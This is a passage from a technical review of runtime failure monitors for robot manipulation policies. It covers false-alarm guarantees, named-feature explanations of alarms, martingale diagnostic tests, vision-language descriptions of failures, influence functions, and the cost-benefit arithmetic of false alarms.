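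The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because the ranking argument depends on the new run being as typical as the old ones. If the hospital dims its corridors at night or the supplier updates the policy, every successful run might score above 0.74, and the false-alarm rate could approach 100%. This is a serious weakness because changed conditions are a major reason to have a monitor. The guarantee also does not strictly apply when Gu and colleagues test SAFE on unfamiliar tasks, since they calibrate it on familiar ones.

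FIPER's results suggest how far false alarms can exceed a guaranteed limit. Römer and colleagues tried two kinds of threshold that come with a guarantee on the false-alarm rate. The limits averaged 5.5%, but false alarms occurred in 13% of successful runs with one kind and 16% with the other. Either of two departures from the guarantee's conditions could explain the excess. The test runs included altered block sizes and rope positions, which the guarantee does not cover, and the researchers used the same runs to train and calibrate the unfamiliarity score, which their proof does not strictly allow.

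Many monitors use a threshold that changes during the run, because some phases of a task normally produce higher scores than others. The guarantee still holds if engineers draw a band around the average successful run that is wide enough to contain the chosen share of *whole* runs. Calibrating the threshold separately for each moment loses the guarantee, because a long run has many chances to exceed the threshold. FIPER performed best overall with separate calibration, catching 91% of failures with false alarms in 35% of successful runs. With the band, it caught 72% of failures with false alarms in 16% of successful runs.

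Combining two scores also changes the guarantee on false alarms. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores trigger, so it can't raise more alarms than either score would alone. ReAP raises one when either score triggers, so two branches that each limit false alarms to α of successful runs could together produce them in up to 2α. Liu and colleagues say that their thresholds are meant to meet a limit but don't strictly guarantee it.

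### Detection results in simulation and on physical robots

Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on ten simulated household tasks with α set to 0.15, using 150 runs with OpenVLA and 150 with π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. With OpenVLA, ReAP caught 62 of 75 failures and raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs (28%). With π0, it caught 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms in 3 of 90 successful runs (3%). The tasks and the monitor's design were the same, so a false-alarm rate measured on one policy is weak evidence of the rate on another.

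The table gives averages over several threshold settings. π0.5 is a later version of π0, and FIPER's policies each learned a single task.

| Robot | Monitor | Policy | Task | Balanced accuracy | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | ReAP | OpenVLA | ten household tasks | 0.77 | 33% of run |
| Simulated | ReAP | π0 | same ten tasks | 0.87 | 40% |
| Simulated | FIPER | single-task | sorting blocks | 0.66 | 32% |
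| Simulated | FIPER | single-task | stacking blocks | 0.73 | 28% |
| Simulated | FIPER | single-task | pushing a T-shaped block | 0.71 | 32% |
| Physical | FIPER | single-task | folding a rope | 0.85 | 33% |
| Physical | FIPER | single-task | pushing a chair | 0.96 | 27% |
| Physical | ReAP | π0.5 | folding cloth | 0.71 | – |
| Physical | ReAP | π0.5 | stacking plates | 0.90 | – |
| Physical | ReAP | π0.5 | picking up cubes | 0.80 | – |

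The alarm times are only roughly comparable, because ReAP's average counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run, while FIPER's excludes missed failures. FIPER's better results on physical robots probably reflect the choice of tasks. ReAP's physical-robot results come from 40 test runs per task, and Liu and colleagues do not report a separate false-alarm rate for those runs.

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on physical robots with two VLAs and six tasks, with about 80 runs each. They summarise its performance over all possible thresholds in one number, which is 1 for a perfect monitor. Across the tasks, this number ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for X-VLA, the smaller VLA, but from 0.63 to 0.96 for π0.5. They warn against relying on the monitor alone around people.

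A monitor can score higher on accuracy by raising its alarms later. In Liu and colleagues' tests with OpenVLA, FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP (0.81 against 0.77), but its alarms came on average almost half a run after the failure began, while ReAP's came 8% of a run before it. These times are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began. SAFE showed the same trade-off. With its original training labels, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80, but its average alarm time was 93% of the way through the run. With ReAP's rising labels, the alarms came at 64%, and balanced accuracy fell to 0.69. Liu and colleagues designed one of the monitors they compared, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

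Failures are still hard to detect on unfamiliar tasks. On new tasks in simulation, SAFE gave the failed run a higher score than the successful one in about 78% of pairs. ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA dropped to 0.68 on three new tasks, even though Liu and colleagues had recalibrated the thresholds on those tasks. The other monitors they tested did slightly worse.

### Why the score does not lead back to the trigger

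A monitor that made no mistakes could still raise alarms that don't show what triggered them, because accuracy depends only on which runs score high, not on why. To run SAFE on OpenVLA, Liu and colleagues condensed the policy's activity at each moment into 4,096 numbers. Knowing the score gives only one equation in these 4,096 unknowns. If the classifier is a simple weighted sum, the activity can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. Adding layers to the classifier makes the equation more complicated but doesn't provide any more equations.

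Suppose the hospital robot has an arm for placing medicine boxes on a counter, and its policy's activity consists of three numbers, a, b and c. The monitor has learned to compute x = 2a − b + c − 1 and converts x to a score with the logistic function from the corridor example.

| Run | a | b | c | x | Score | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.93 | The box is slipping out of the gripper |
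| Tuesday | 0.3 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.93 | The lights are off, but the grip is secure |

Suppose a robot's alarm goes off on Monday and again on Tuesday, with identical values of the score x. On Monday, the robot will drop the box unless somebody steps in, but Tuesday's alarm is false because the robot would have completed the delivery. Showing the operator more decimal places of x would not help them tell the two cases apart.

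In the corridor example, the monitor added up closeness, speed and unfamiliarity, so an engineer could have identified the trigger from a log of the three contributions. Here, a log would show only that *a* contributed 3.8 on Monday and that the largest contribution on Tuesday was 1.8, from *c*. An engineer could conclude that the two alarms had different triggers, but could not use the log to connect *a* with slipping, because *a* has no plain meaning of its own. Recovering the trigger requires both the numbers behind the score and a way to translate them into named features, as Ahmed and colleagues attempt to do.

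Some monitors could also report which of their scores crossed its threshold, with almost no extra work. Of the 62 OpenVLA failures that ReAP caught, the predictor alone caught 17, the detector alone caught 4, and both caught 41. In about a third of these cases, an operator could therefore have learned whether the problem was in the planned movement or in the current picture. This would add nothing with FIPER, because both scores are above their thresholds at every alarm. Even with ReAP, the operator may still not learn what went wrong. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the gripper rotated too far while grasping and only the predictor raised an alarm. An operator could have learned from the alert that the planned movement looked risky, but not that the rotation was the problem.

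## Finding out what set off a learned alarm

Dividing a score among its inputs is easy when the inputs have names. Castellini, Morasso and Farinelli (2022), in *HMM-based anomaly interpretation for intelligent robots in Industry 4.0*, did this for a wheeled robot that was supposed to cross a laboratory but headed for a window instead. Their monitor had learned normal behaviour from two good trips totalling 64 seconds. It measured how much the robot's last few seconds of behaviour differed from normal, using a distance with separate terms for the robot's position, its heading and its laser readings to the left, front and right.

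The terms for the left and front lasers rose first, the right laser's term followed about two seconds later, and one of the position terms rose only after that. The laser readings had therefore gone wrong before the robot was far off course. Once the split had identified these readings as the trigger, the robot's operators, who knew the room, could suggest a cause. A curtain had covered the window on the good trips but not on this one, so the laser had probably measured distances outside the room. Closing the curtain and repeating the trip would have tested this explanation, but Castellini and colleagues do not report doing so.

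A split like this needs named inputs, which a monitor that reads a policy's internal activity does not have.

### Giving names to a policy's activity

MIND, the monitor that Ahmed and colleagues built, first breaks the policy's activity into parts that can have names. It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns. In the OpenVLA layer that MIND reads, the list x has 4,096 numbers for each image patch, instruction word and part of the coming action. The autoencoder learns 16,384 patterns, called features, and approximates x as

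x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

where uᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, αᵢ is how strongly that feature is on (never below zero) and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the features, with λ setting the balance. As a result, only about fifty features are on at once. If the policy keeps track of something that is true only some of the time, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl, a separate feature for it helps rebuild x while adding little to the activity penalty. Training needs no labels. The reconstruction isn't perfect, and on one set of tasks it left 22% of the variation unexplained at new starting positions.

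A feature starts out as a direction without a name. Previously, a person would look at the moments when a feature was strongest and write down what they had in common. Ahmed and colleagues instead fix a list of concepts in advance. Some describe the state of the scene ("bowl grasped") and others describe what the policy is about to do ("gripper closing next"). A feature gets a name only if the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases in which the feature fires, and the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases in which the concept is true. The name must then pass the same test on runs that were not used to choose it, with firings spread over at least five runs. For OpenVLA, these runs included new starting positions and a task that was new to MIND. Names passed for both kinds of concept, but the same rule produced no names when applied to OpenVLA's raw coordinates, random directions or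 an untrained copy of the policy.

The 5% requirement is low enough that a feature can be off for most of the time that its concept is true. An inactive feature is therefore fairly weak evidence that the policy has not detected the concept. Concepts often have several features, which helps, but many of MIND's explanations depend on features that stayed off.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the named features affect the policy's actions by holding one feature at a high value while the simulated robot worked. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. With π0.5, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Holding the feature for +x movement at a high value cut the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. Directions found with labelled data produced the same reversal, so the feature was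 probably not misnamed. An engineer can read such a feature as a sign of the coming movement but shouldn't assume that increasing it will produce that movement.

### Dividing the score exactly

Only named features enter the monitor. This guarantees that every alarm has a named trigger, but a failure that shows up only in unnamed features will go unnoticed. For each named feature, the monitor keeps five numbers: whether it is on now, how much of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was on, and how often it has recently switched on or off. If z is the list of all these numbers, the score is a weighted sum, s = w·z + w₀. Let z̄ be the average of z in successful runs and s̄ the score of that average. Then

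s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Each term is how far one number has drifted from its usual value, multiplied by that number's weight. Adding up the terms that belong to one concept gives that concept's exact contribution to the alarm.

Suppose the hospital robot's arm had a monitor like this on Monday, when the medicine box was slipping. In this simplified example, each concept has one number, the share of recent frames in which its feature was on.

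| Concept | Usual value | Value at the alarm | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | +1.8 |
| Box held | 0.6 | 0.0 | −2 | +1.2 |
| Arm moving down next | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.1 |

If an average successful moment scores −2.0, this one scores −2.0 + 3.1 = 1.1, which is above a threshold of, say, 0.5. The second row shows how an absence can raise the score. The alert could read "Keeps trying to close the gripper; box not registered as held", which gives the operator a reason to check the gripper.

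Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the method with the gripper that closes short of the bowl. The feature for "gripper closing next" comes on while the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is off. If the estimate of the bowl's position had been wrong, the policy would presumably have represented the gripper as near the bowl when it closed, so MIND reports an early decision to close rather than a poor position estimate.

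Real alarms are less clear-cut. In one run with the bowl, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence and a forward movement for 13%. The largest share, 32%, came from features that were off but are on in every ordinary frame. That accurately describes the score, but an operator can learn little more from it than that something was unusual.

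The language model that writes the note on each failure receives only text drawn from the monitor: the instruction, when each named concept was on, what a successful run would have shown by then, the time of the alarm, and the main contributions to it. The model is not given the camera images, and its prompt limits it to the listed concepts.

### Good detection with poor diagnosis

Ahmed and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. On π0.5 in simulation, MIND reached 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that read the full, unnamed activity. This is a tie, because with 77 failed and 88 successful runs, the difference is about 20 of 6,776 pairs. MIND also halved the false-alarm rate from 6% to 3% of successful runs, or from about five runs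 to three. It raised its alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor.

The 0.991 came from a version of the monitor that uses decision trees, and the exact division applies only to a weighted sum. The figures for OpenVLA are a better guide to how much accuracy is lost by requiring names. The named monitor scored 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92 on three sets of tasks, and the unnamed one scored 1.00, 0.91 and 0.92, so the loss seems very small.

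Ahmed and colleagues tested several monitors, specified in advance, on a physical robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The best one, which averaged a weighted sum with two other kinds of score, caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful runs. It typically raised the alarm two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The standard version could not be reliably distinguished from guessing. They attribute this to the short recordings, since the operator stopped each failing run so early that only 9 to 14% of its frames showed the failure.

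The notes did much worse than the alarms. For OpenVLA, they gave the right failure type for 15 of 48 failures, and the results varied widely between sets of tasks. On the set where MIND perfectly separated failed from successful runs (AUROC 1.00), the notes were right for 2 of 19 failures. On the other two sets, they were right for 9 of 14 and 4 of 15. On the stove task, they were right for 3 of the 8 failures that could be scored. The other three could not be scored because the robot's hand hid the lid.

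A better language model would probably not help much, because the record lacks concepts for the decisive phases of the task. A simple mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16 of the 48 right. The language model had the rule's answer in its prompt and kept it in 41 cases.

### Faithful to the monitor or correct about the world

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what changed the monitor's score, and correct if it identifies what went wrong in the world. Ahmed and colleagues tested the two separately, so MIND's results show how much they can differ.

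When the researchers asked the language model about the grasp, the hold, the placing and the motion, 85 to 89% of its answers for OpenVLA matched what the monitor had recorded, and 75% did for π0.5. The weighted sum guarantees that the ranking of concepts is faithful to the score. The ranking was also fairly stable: when the researchers refitted the monitor on resampled data, the top concept typically stayed among the top three in 90 to 95% of the refits. But the record itself can still be wrong. On the stove task, features for holding the lid sometimes fired briefly in runs where the robot never grasped it. A note based on those features could match the record and still report that the robot had failed to place the lid, when the robot had never picked it up.

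A published claim that an explanation is faithful is a guarantee only about the monitor, though it sounds like one about the robot. An engineer debugging the monitor needs faithful explanations, because one that is faithful but wrong reveals the monitor's mistake. To decide whether to send a porter, an operator needs the explanation to be correct, and most of the notes for OpenVLA were not.

### Several tests at once

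Another approach identifies which part of the system has changed, without describing the particular failure. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, run several statistical tests side by side, each on different data from the same robot. Their main example is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. One test covers the camera images and another covers the system's outputs, which are estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A worn camera makes the images grainy but should leave the pattern of outputs roughly unchanged, whereas a new airport changes both.

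Each test works like a series of fair bets. A small neural network tries to tell new data from old. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than a coin toss. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, after n guesses of which S were correct, holds

M = e^S / (0.5 + 0.5e)^n

A correct guess multiplies the stake by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. These average to 1, so the expected stake stays the same when the network is only guessing, which makes the sequence of stakes a martingale. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022), which introduced the single-test version, relies on a theorem that such a sequence rarely grows very large. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100, because the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 100 if the network is only guessing. The earliest an alarm can occur is after 13 guesses, if all of them are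 correct. With three tests running, the chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is at most 3%.

In simulation, the image test detected a degrading camera after 14.9 samples on average, close to the minimum of 13, and the output test detected a new airport after 21.7. An older martingale method needed 38.1 samples for the camera and 62.8 for the airport. On a physical robot that floats on a smooth table to imitate weightlessness, the new method took 23.5 and 18.2 steps, compared with 31.9 and 58.3 for the older one. Neither method raised a false alarm in these experiments.

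Hindy and colleagues also measured how much a correct diagnosis helps. The table shows the error in the aircraft's estimated position and heading after each response. Before the change, the error was 0.17.

| Change | No response | General retraining | Wrong remedy | Right remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

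The right remedy was a new camera in the first case and retraining weighted towards recent data in the second. Replacing the camera at a new airport barely helped. In a longer simulation, there were no crashes when maintenance followed the tests, and an average of between 3.5 and 5.6 when it followed fixed schedules.

The diagnosis depends on which test raises an alarm first, because one change can eventually set off more than one test. A degraded camera eventually disturbs the outputs too, and the output test raised an alarm after about 26 samples. In an experiment with a third test for brightness, the matching test came first in every trial for the degraded camera and the new airport, and in 89% of trials for a change in brightness. These are the best diagnostic results in this section, but the task was also the easiest, because the only possible answers were two or three changes that the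 designers had anticipated and built tests for.

The method also can't explain a single event. Hindy and colleagues point out that a claim about a changed pattern needs more than one sample, and they intend their alarms to inform decisions about later runs. The hospital's operator couldn't use it to find out why the robot stopped at ten past two, though by the end of the week a technician might learn from it that the problem is a failing camera rather than the building.

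### Asking a language model that can see

Vision-language models, also called multimodal large language models (MLLMs), can describe a failure without access to the policy. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the last few frames before each collision and asked for a description and a reason. A second model, o4-mini, sorted the reasons into categories and assigned each recording to one. They tried this on dashcam videos from human-driven cars and on 228 collisions of a robot driving around simulated offices.

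For the office robot, the most common category was thin objects that stick out, such as the legs of folding chairs (40 to 45%), followed by blank surfaces such as white cabinets (20 to 25%). These are plausible weaknesses for a robot that navigates by camera, and earlier work had found that the same system had trouble with walls and chairs. The researchers collected about 40,000 new training samples around such places and retrained the policy. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%.

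This result is useful but is weak evidence that the descriptions were right. Gupta and colleagues compared the retrained policy with the old one, not with a policy that had received as much new data from random places. Extra practice near obstacles could well have helped even if half the descriptions were wrong.

The categories also improved a monitor. A language model that watched the office robot's camera caught 65% of failures with the list of categories and 52% without it, with false alarms in about 1% of safe runs or fewer. In a different building, the version with the list caught 68%, but false alarms rose to 14%. On the dashcam videos, the list raised the share of collisions caught from 43% to 71% and the false alarm rate from 15% to 28%. Some of that gain may have come simply from raising alarms more readily. Both language models are well over a year old. Newer ones would probably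 describe the scenes better, but they would still have no access to what happened inside the policy.

### Was the account made up afterwards?

A language model can give a reason even when it has not found one. The prompts that Gupta and colleagues used increase this risk because they tell the model that the robot collides in the last image and require a reason in a fixed format, with no option to answer that the cause is unclear. The researchers acknowledge that such models can produce "plausible-sounding but incorrect failure explanations". They inspected the categories but did not score individual reasons against known causes.

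An easy way to check a model's explanations is to include successful runs among those it reviews, without saying which they are. If the model finds faults in them just as readily, its account of a real failure deserves little trust. Ahmed and colleagues ran a version of this check. Their language model correctly called 11 of 12 successful OpenVLA runs normal, and 7 of 8 on the stove task. On a cup-stacking task, it called only one or two of eight successful runs normal. It also identified the right failure in 4 of 10 failed runs on that task, but this is weak evidence that it can diagnose failures there, because it also found faults in most of the successful ones.

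This check exposes a model that always reports a fault, but it can't show whether a particular explanation is right. Testing an explanation requires changing the supposed cause and seeing what happens. If the explanation is "thin chair legs", an engineer can replace the chair with a solid box in the simulator and replay the approach. If the robot still drives into the box, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. Gupta and colleagues suggest such tests as future work.

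An explanation of the monitor can be tested in a similar way without running the robot again. In the example with the medicine box, removing the contribution of "gripper closing next" lowers the score from 1.1 to −0.7, below the threshold, so the alarm depended on that concept. Removing "arm moving down next" only lowers the score to 1.0, so an alert that named the arm's movement as the trigger would be unfaithful. Testing what caused the failure itself would mean suppressing the early decision to close and seeing whether the robot then picked up the box. Ahmed and colleagues have a tool that could do this by holding features at chosen values, but they used it to test the names given to features, not the diagnosis of a particular failure.

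The objection therefore holds for untested accounts, including most of those that language models write from video. But a guess that takes almost no effort to produce and leads an engineer to the right chair is still worth having, as long as nobody records it as the confirmed cause.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

Many policies learn by imitating demonstrations, so a bad habit may come from a bad example. Influence functions estimate how much each example contributed. The direct way to find out would be to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy and compare, but that is far too expensive to repeat for thousands of demonstrations. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation, which *TUCO* (2026), a recent method for choosing robot training data, uses for the same reason. If f measures some behaviour of the policy and ℓ is the training error on a demonstration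 z, the influence of z on f is

Ψ = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Both gradients are taken with respect to the policy's weights. ∇f is the direction of weight change that would most increase f, and −∇ℓ is the direction in which training on the demonstration moves the weights. H describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. A positive Ψ means that emphasizing the demonstration slightly more in training would increase f.

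Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply this to whole runs. They calculate how much each demonstration raised the probability of each action the robot took. They add up these values over each run, reverse the sign if the run failed, and average over many runs. A demonstration that mainly encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a negative average. Agia's dissertation presents this as a way to trace failures after deployment back to the demonstrations behind them.

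Suppose the hospital's arm learned from 200 demonstrations, and in 12 of them the teacher closed the gripper early because the boxes were larger. If those 12 rank highest for Monday's failure, an engineer can find the problem by watching the recordings. No language model is needed to explain the failure, but the engineer still has to work out what the recordings have in common.

The usual test is to drop the demonstrations that the method ranks as harmful or useless and retrain. Agia and colleagues report that training on less than a third of the data, chosen this way, could match the best results on a standard set of simulated tasks. Their method was limited to small policies that each learned one task. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted it to π0, which has billions of parameters. They cut the computation for 50 tasks from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours (hours of work for one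 graphics processor).

On six tasks with physical robots, Xu and colleagues trained on the best two thirds of the demonstrations and reached a success rate of 68%, compared with 60% for all the data and 50% for a random two thirds. Each figure comes from 150 trials, so the gain over the full data could be chance, though the gain over the random selection is less likely to be. Selecting demonstrations by conventional measures of quality gave 47%, which suggests that people can't easily see which examples matter.

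These experiments test the ranking as a whole, not whether a particular demonstration caused a particular failure. The formula also describes a tiny change in the weight of one demonstration, and removing a third of the data is a much larger change. Influence functions explain the policy's behaviour, so they can help to find the cause of a failure but not what triggered the alarm.

### Speed, access and testing

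The methods differ most in how soon they give an answer, what they need to see and whether anyone has checked the explanation itself.

| Method | When the answer comes | What it needs | How the explanation was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score split by sensor (Castellini and colleagues) | While the robot moves | Named sensor readings | One case, with a probable cause suggested by operators |
| Named features (Ahmed and colleagues) | At the alarm, after preparation for each policy | The policy's internal activity and labelled recordings | Against the simulator and the robot's labels; failure type usually wrong |
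| Parallel tests (Hindy and colleagues) | After about 15 to 25 samples | The system's inputs and outputs | Against changes the researchers introduced; 89 to 100% right |
| Description from video (Gupta and colleagues) | After the failure, or about a second before a collision when used as a monitor | Camera images | By inspection; individual reasons not scored |
| Influence functions (Xu and colleagues) | After many GPU-hours | The policy's weights, its training data and recorded runs | By retraining on the selected data |

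For many buyers, the choice of method will probably depend on what they can access. A hospital that leases its robot may be able to get the camera recordings and sensor logs, but the supplier is unlikely to hand over the policy's weights or the demonstrations. The hospital could then split a score by sensor, run parallel tests or ask a language model about the video, but would depend on the supplier for the other methods. Only the split by sensor and the named features can explain an individual alarm quickly enough for an operator with a stopped robot. The split by sensor has been tried on one anomaly, and the named features usually indicate the wrong type of failure.

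## How many false alarms are worth tolerating

Even if a monitor has low error rates, most of its alarms can be false, because the share of alarms that are right also depends on the base rate, which is the share of runs in which something goes wrong.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of clean runs. If p is the base rate, d the share of violations caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

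share of alarms that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If one run in ten has a violation, this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. The table shows the results over 10,000 runs at other base rates.

| Runs with a violation | Violations caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 3,000 | 333 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

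The first row resembles the simulated kitchens of Fan and colleagues, where at least a third of successful runs broke some rule, often a minor one. The last row is closer to how often a hospital would expect a robot to break a serious norm, such as keeping out of the isolation ward. The most important alarms are therefore the least likely to be correct. The share of alarms that are correct also falls as the robot improves, because halving the number of violations leaves the number of false alarms almost unchanged.

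If one run in a thousand is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.09% for half the alarms to be right. Conformal calibration would need at least about 1,100 successful runs to guarantee that rate.

Having many norms makes this worse. If the hospital robot had a separate monitor for each of its forty norms, and each monitor had a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, 87% of clean runs would set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Keeping the overall rate at 5% would require a rate of about 0.13% per monitor.

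An alarm that is right 2% of the time can still be worth having, just as people keep smoke detectors that are mostly set off by cooking. Whether it is worth having depends on how burdensome it is to respond and how much harm a response can still prevent.

### Replaying a failure with a different response

*RESCUE* measures this in a simulator. While the robot works, the software saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. The researchers can later restore each saved state as often as they like and try different responses from exactly the same moment.

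One response to an alarm is to let the policy continue. A replay can succeed where the original run failed because small random disturbances affect the arm's movements. Another response is a fixed recovery script, in which the robot freezes, lowers the arm and opens the gripper if necessary, draws back, and returns control to the policy. The third is to stop and start again. The researchers did not need to replay this response because they could calculate the resulting loss.

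They ran two policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA), for 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed. They made 128,340 replays from the saved states. As a check, they also repeated 3,000 replays with the same random settings, and all reproduced the recorded movements exactly.

A moment counts as recoverable if at least one of the allowed responses has at least a 50% chance of finishing the task in the time left. The estimate of that chance is deliberately cautious, so two successes in four replays are not enough. On a set of tasks with altered conditions, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. In 14 of these failures, there was a moment from which continuing could have saved the run. When the recovery script was also allowed, the number rose to 34. The other 32 runs had no recoverable moment.

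Whether a failure is recoverable depends on the available responses as well as the robot's state. A script can also do worse than letting the robot continue. With a deliberately weakened policy, 50 of 51 failures had a moment from which the robot could recover by continuing, but only 43 had one from which it could recover by using the script.

The chance to act also ended early. When continuing was the only option, the last recoverable moment was typically step 44 of 220. In runs where these events occurred, that was about 7 steps after the first grasp attempt and 34 steps before the robot dropped the object. A monitor triggered by the drop would have detected the failure too late to save the attempt.

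### The break-even false-alarm rate

An alarm that comes too late to save an attempt can still save time, because someone can stop the robot and start again. *RESCUE* gives a formula for the false-alarm rate at which stopping the robot when the alarm sounds loses as much as never intervening. The formula measures losses in resets, where one reset means stopping the robot and setting up the task again.

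f* = p/(1 − p) × d·c·(T_f − t_d) / (1 + c·(t_fa − T_s) + C)

The terms above the line describe what the monitor saves, and those below it describe what a false alarm costs.

- p/(1 − p) is the number of failing runs for each successful one.
- d is the share of failing runs that the monitor catches, and c is the cost of one step of running time.
- T_f − t_d is the number of steps saved by stopping a failing run at step t_d instead of letting it continue to its end at T_f.
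- The 1 is the unnecessary reset after a false alarm.
- c·(t_fa − T_s) adjusts for running time, since a false alarm at step t_fa cuts short a run that would have succeeded at step T_s. It is usually negative.
- C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start if nobody ever intervenes. A false alarm throws away a good run, so the robot has to pay this cost again.

A correct alarm saves only the time left in the failing run, because a failed run needs a reset anyway. A false alarm adds a reset and a whole new attempt, so the break-even false-alarm rate tends to be low.

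Suppose 10% of the hospital robot's runs fail and the monitor catches 90% of them. Failing runs last 220 steps, and the monitor catches them at step 120 on average. False alarms come at step 60 of runs that would have taken 110 steps. Each step counts as 1/220 of a reset.

The first step is to find C. Nine runs in ten succeed at a cost of 110/220 = 0.5. One in ten runs for 220 steps, which costs 1, then needs a reset, which costs another 1, and then starts over at an expected cost of C:

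C = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + C)

This gives C = 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72 resets. The saving is 0.9 × 100/220 = 0.409. The cost of a false alarm is 1 − 50/220 + 0.722 = 1.495. With one failing run for every nine successful ones,

f* = (1/9) × 0.409/1.495 = 0.030

The monitor is therefore worth using only if it raises false alarms in fewer than about 3.0% of successful runs. At 5%, the average would rise from 0.72 to 0.75 resets per completed task, even though the monitor catches nine failures in ten.

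### Why the tested monitors cost more than they saved

The researchers gave resets more weight relative to running time than this example does. They counted a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset, and with that weighting the hospital's limit would drop to 0.8%. For an ideal detector that recognises every failure at the first step, they calculated a limit of only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms occurred.

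The real monitors did much worse than that. One raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. The researchers set its threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, then tested it on new runs.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures caught | 88% | 52% |
| Average alarm in a failing run | step 133 | step 129 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
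| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

With OpenVLA-OFT, acting on this monitor's alarms added 0.084 resets per completed task. A timer that stopped every run still going at step 168 added only 0.004. The researchers tested four kinds of monitor, including one modelled on SAFE, and none clearly reduced resets per completed task for either policy at full strength. When they chose thresholds to minimise that number, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs.

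The usual measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost calculation favoured them over doing nothing in 0 of 15. The results differ partly because every failure in the data ran to the 220-step limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time could separate failed from successful runs perfectly.

The monitor modelled on SAFE did lower the cost slightly with a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, as the formula would suggest when failures are common. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Reducing the cost of responding to alarms may therefore help a hospital more than improving the detector.

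### When a missed failure can injure someone

These limits are about wasted time in a simulator. In the data, a failed run means the arm used up its 220 steps. It breaks nothing, and nobody is nearby to be hurt. The researchers also chose the penalty for a reset instead of measuring it.

The formula can be extended to include injuries. Let H be the expected harm from a failing run that nobody stops, also measured in resets. If one such run in a thousand injures somebody, and the hospital considers an injury as bad as 10,000 resets, H is 10. Each caught failure then saves H as well as some running time. Every new attempt also carries a risk of harm, which raises the cost of starting again by H·p/(1 − p):

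f* = p/(1 − p) × d·(c·(T_f − t_d) + H) / (1 + c·(t_fa − T_s) + C + H·p/(1 − p))

With the other numbers as before, the limit rises quickly.

| Expected harm per unstopped failure | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 resets | 3.0% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 80% |

The limit on false alarms never reaches 90%, the share of failures the monitor catches, however large H becomes. A monitor that stopped 90% of both good and bad runs would be stopping runs at random. The robot would need many more attempts for each delivery, and the extra attempts would cancel out the protection.

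The same calculation applies to rare violations. If one run in a thousand is bad and the timings stay the same, the time saved justifies a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.03%. A rate of 5% becomes worthwhile once the expected harm from a bad run exceeds about 74 resets, or roughly six hours of work if a reset takes five minutes. Preventing a serious injury is worth that much time, so a hospital could reasonably keep a monitor even if 98% of its alarms were false.

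This conclusion holds only if the alarm comes before the injury, since otherwise the saving doesn't include H. It also assumes that stopping is harmless. If stopping can cause harm, false alarms add risk and the limit falls again.

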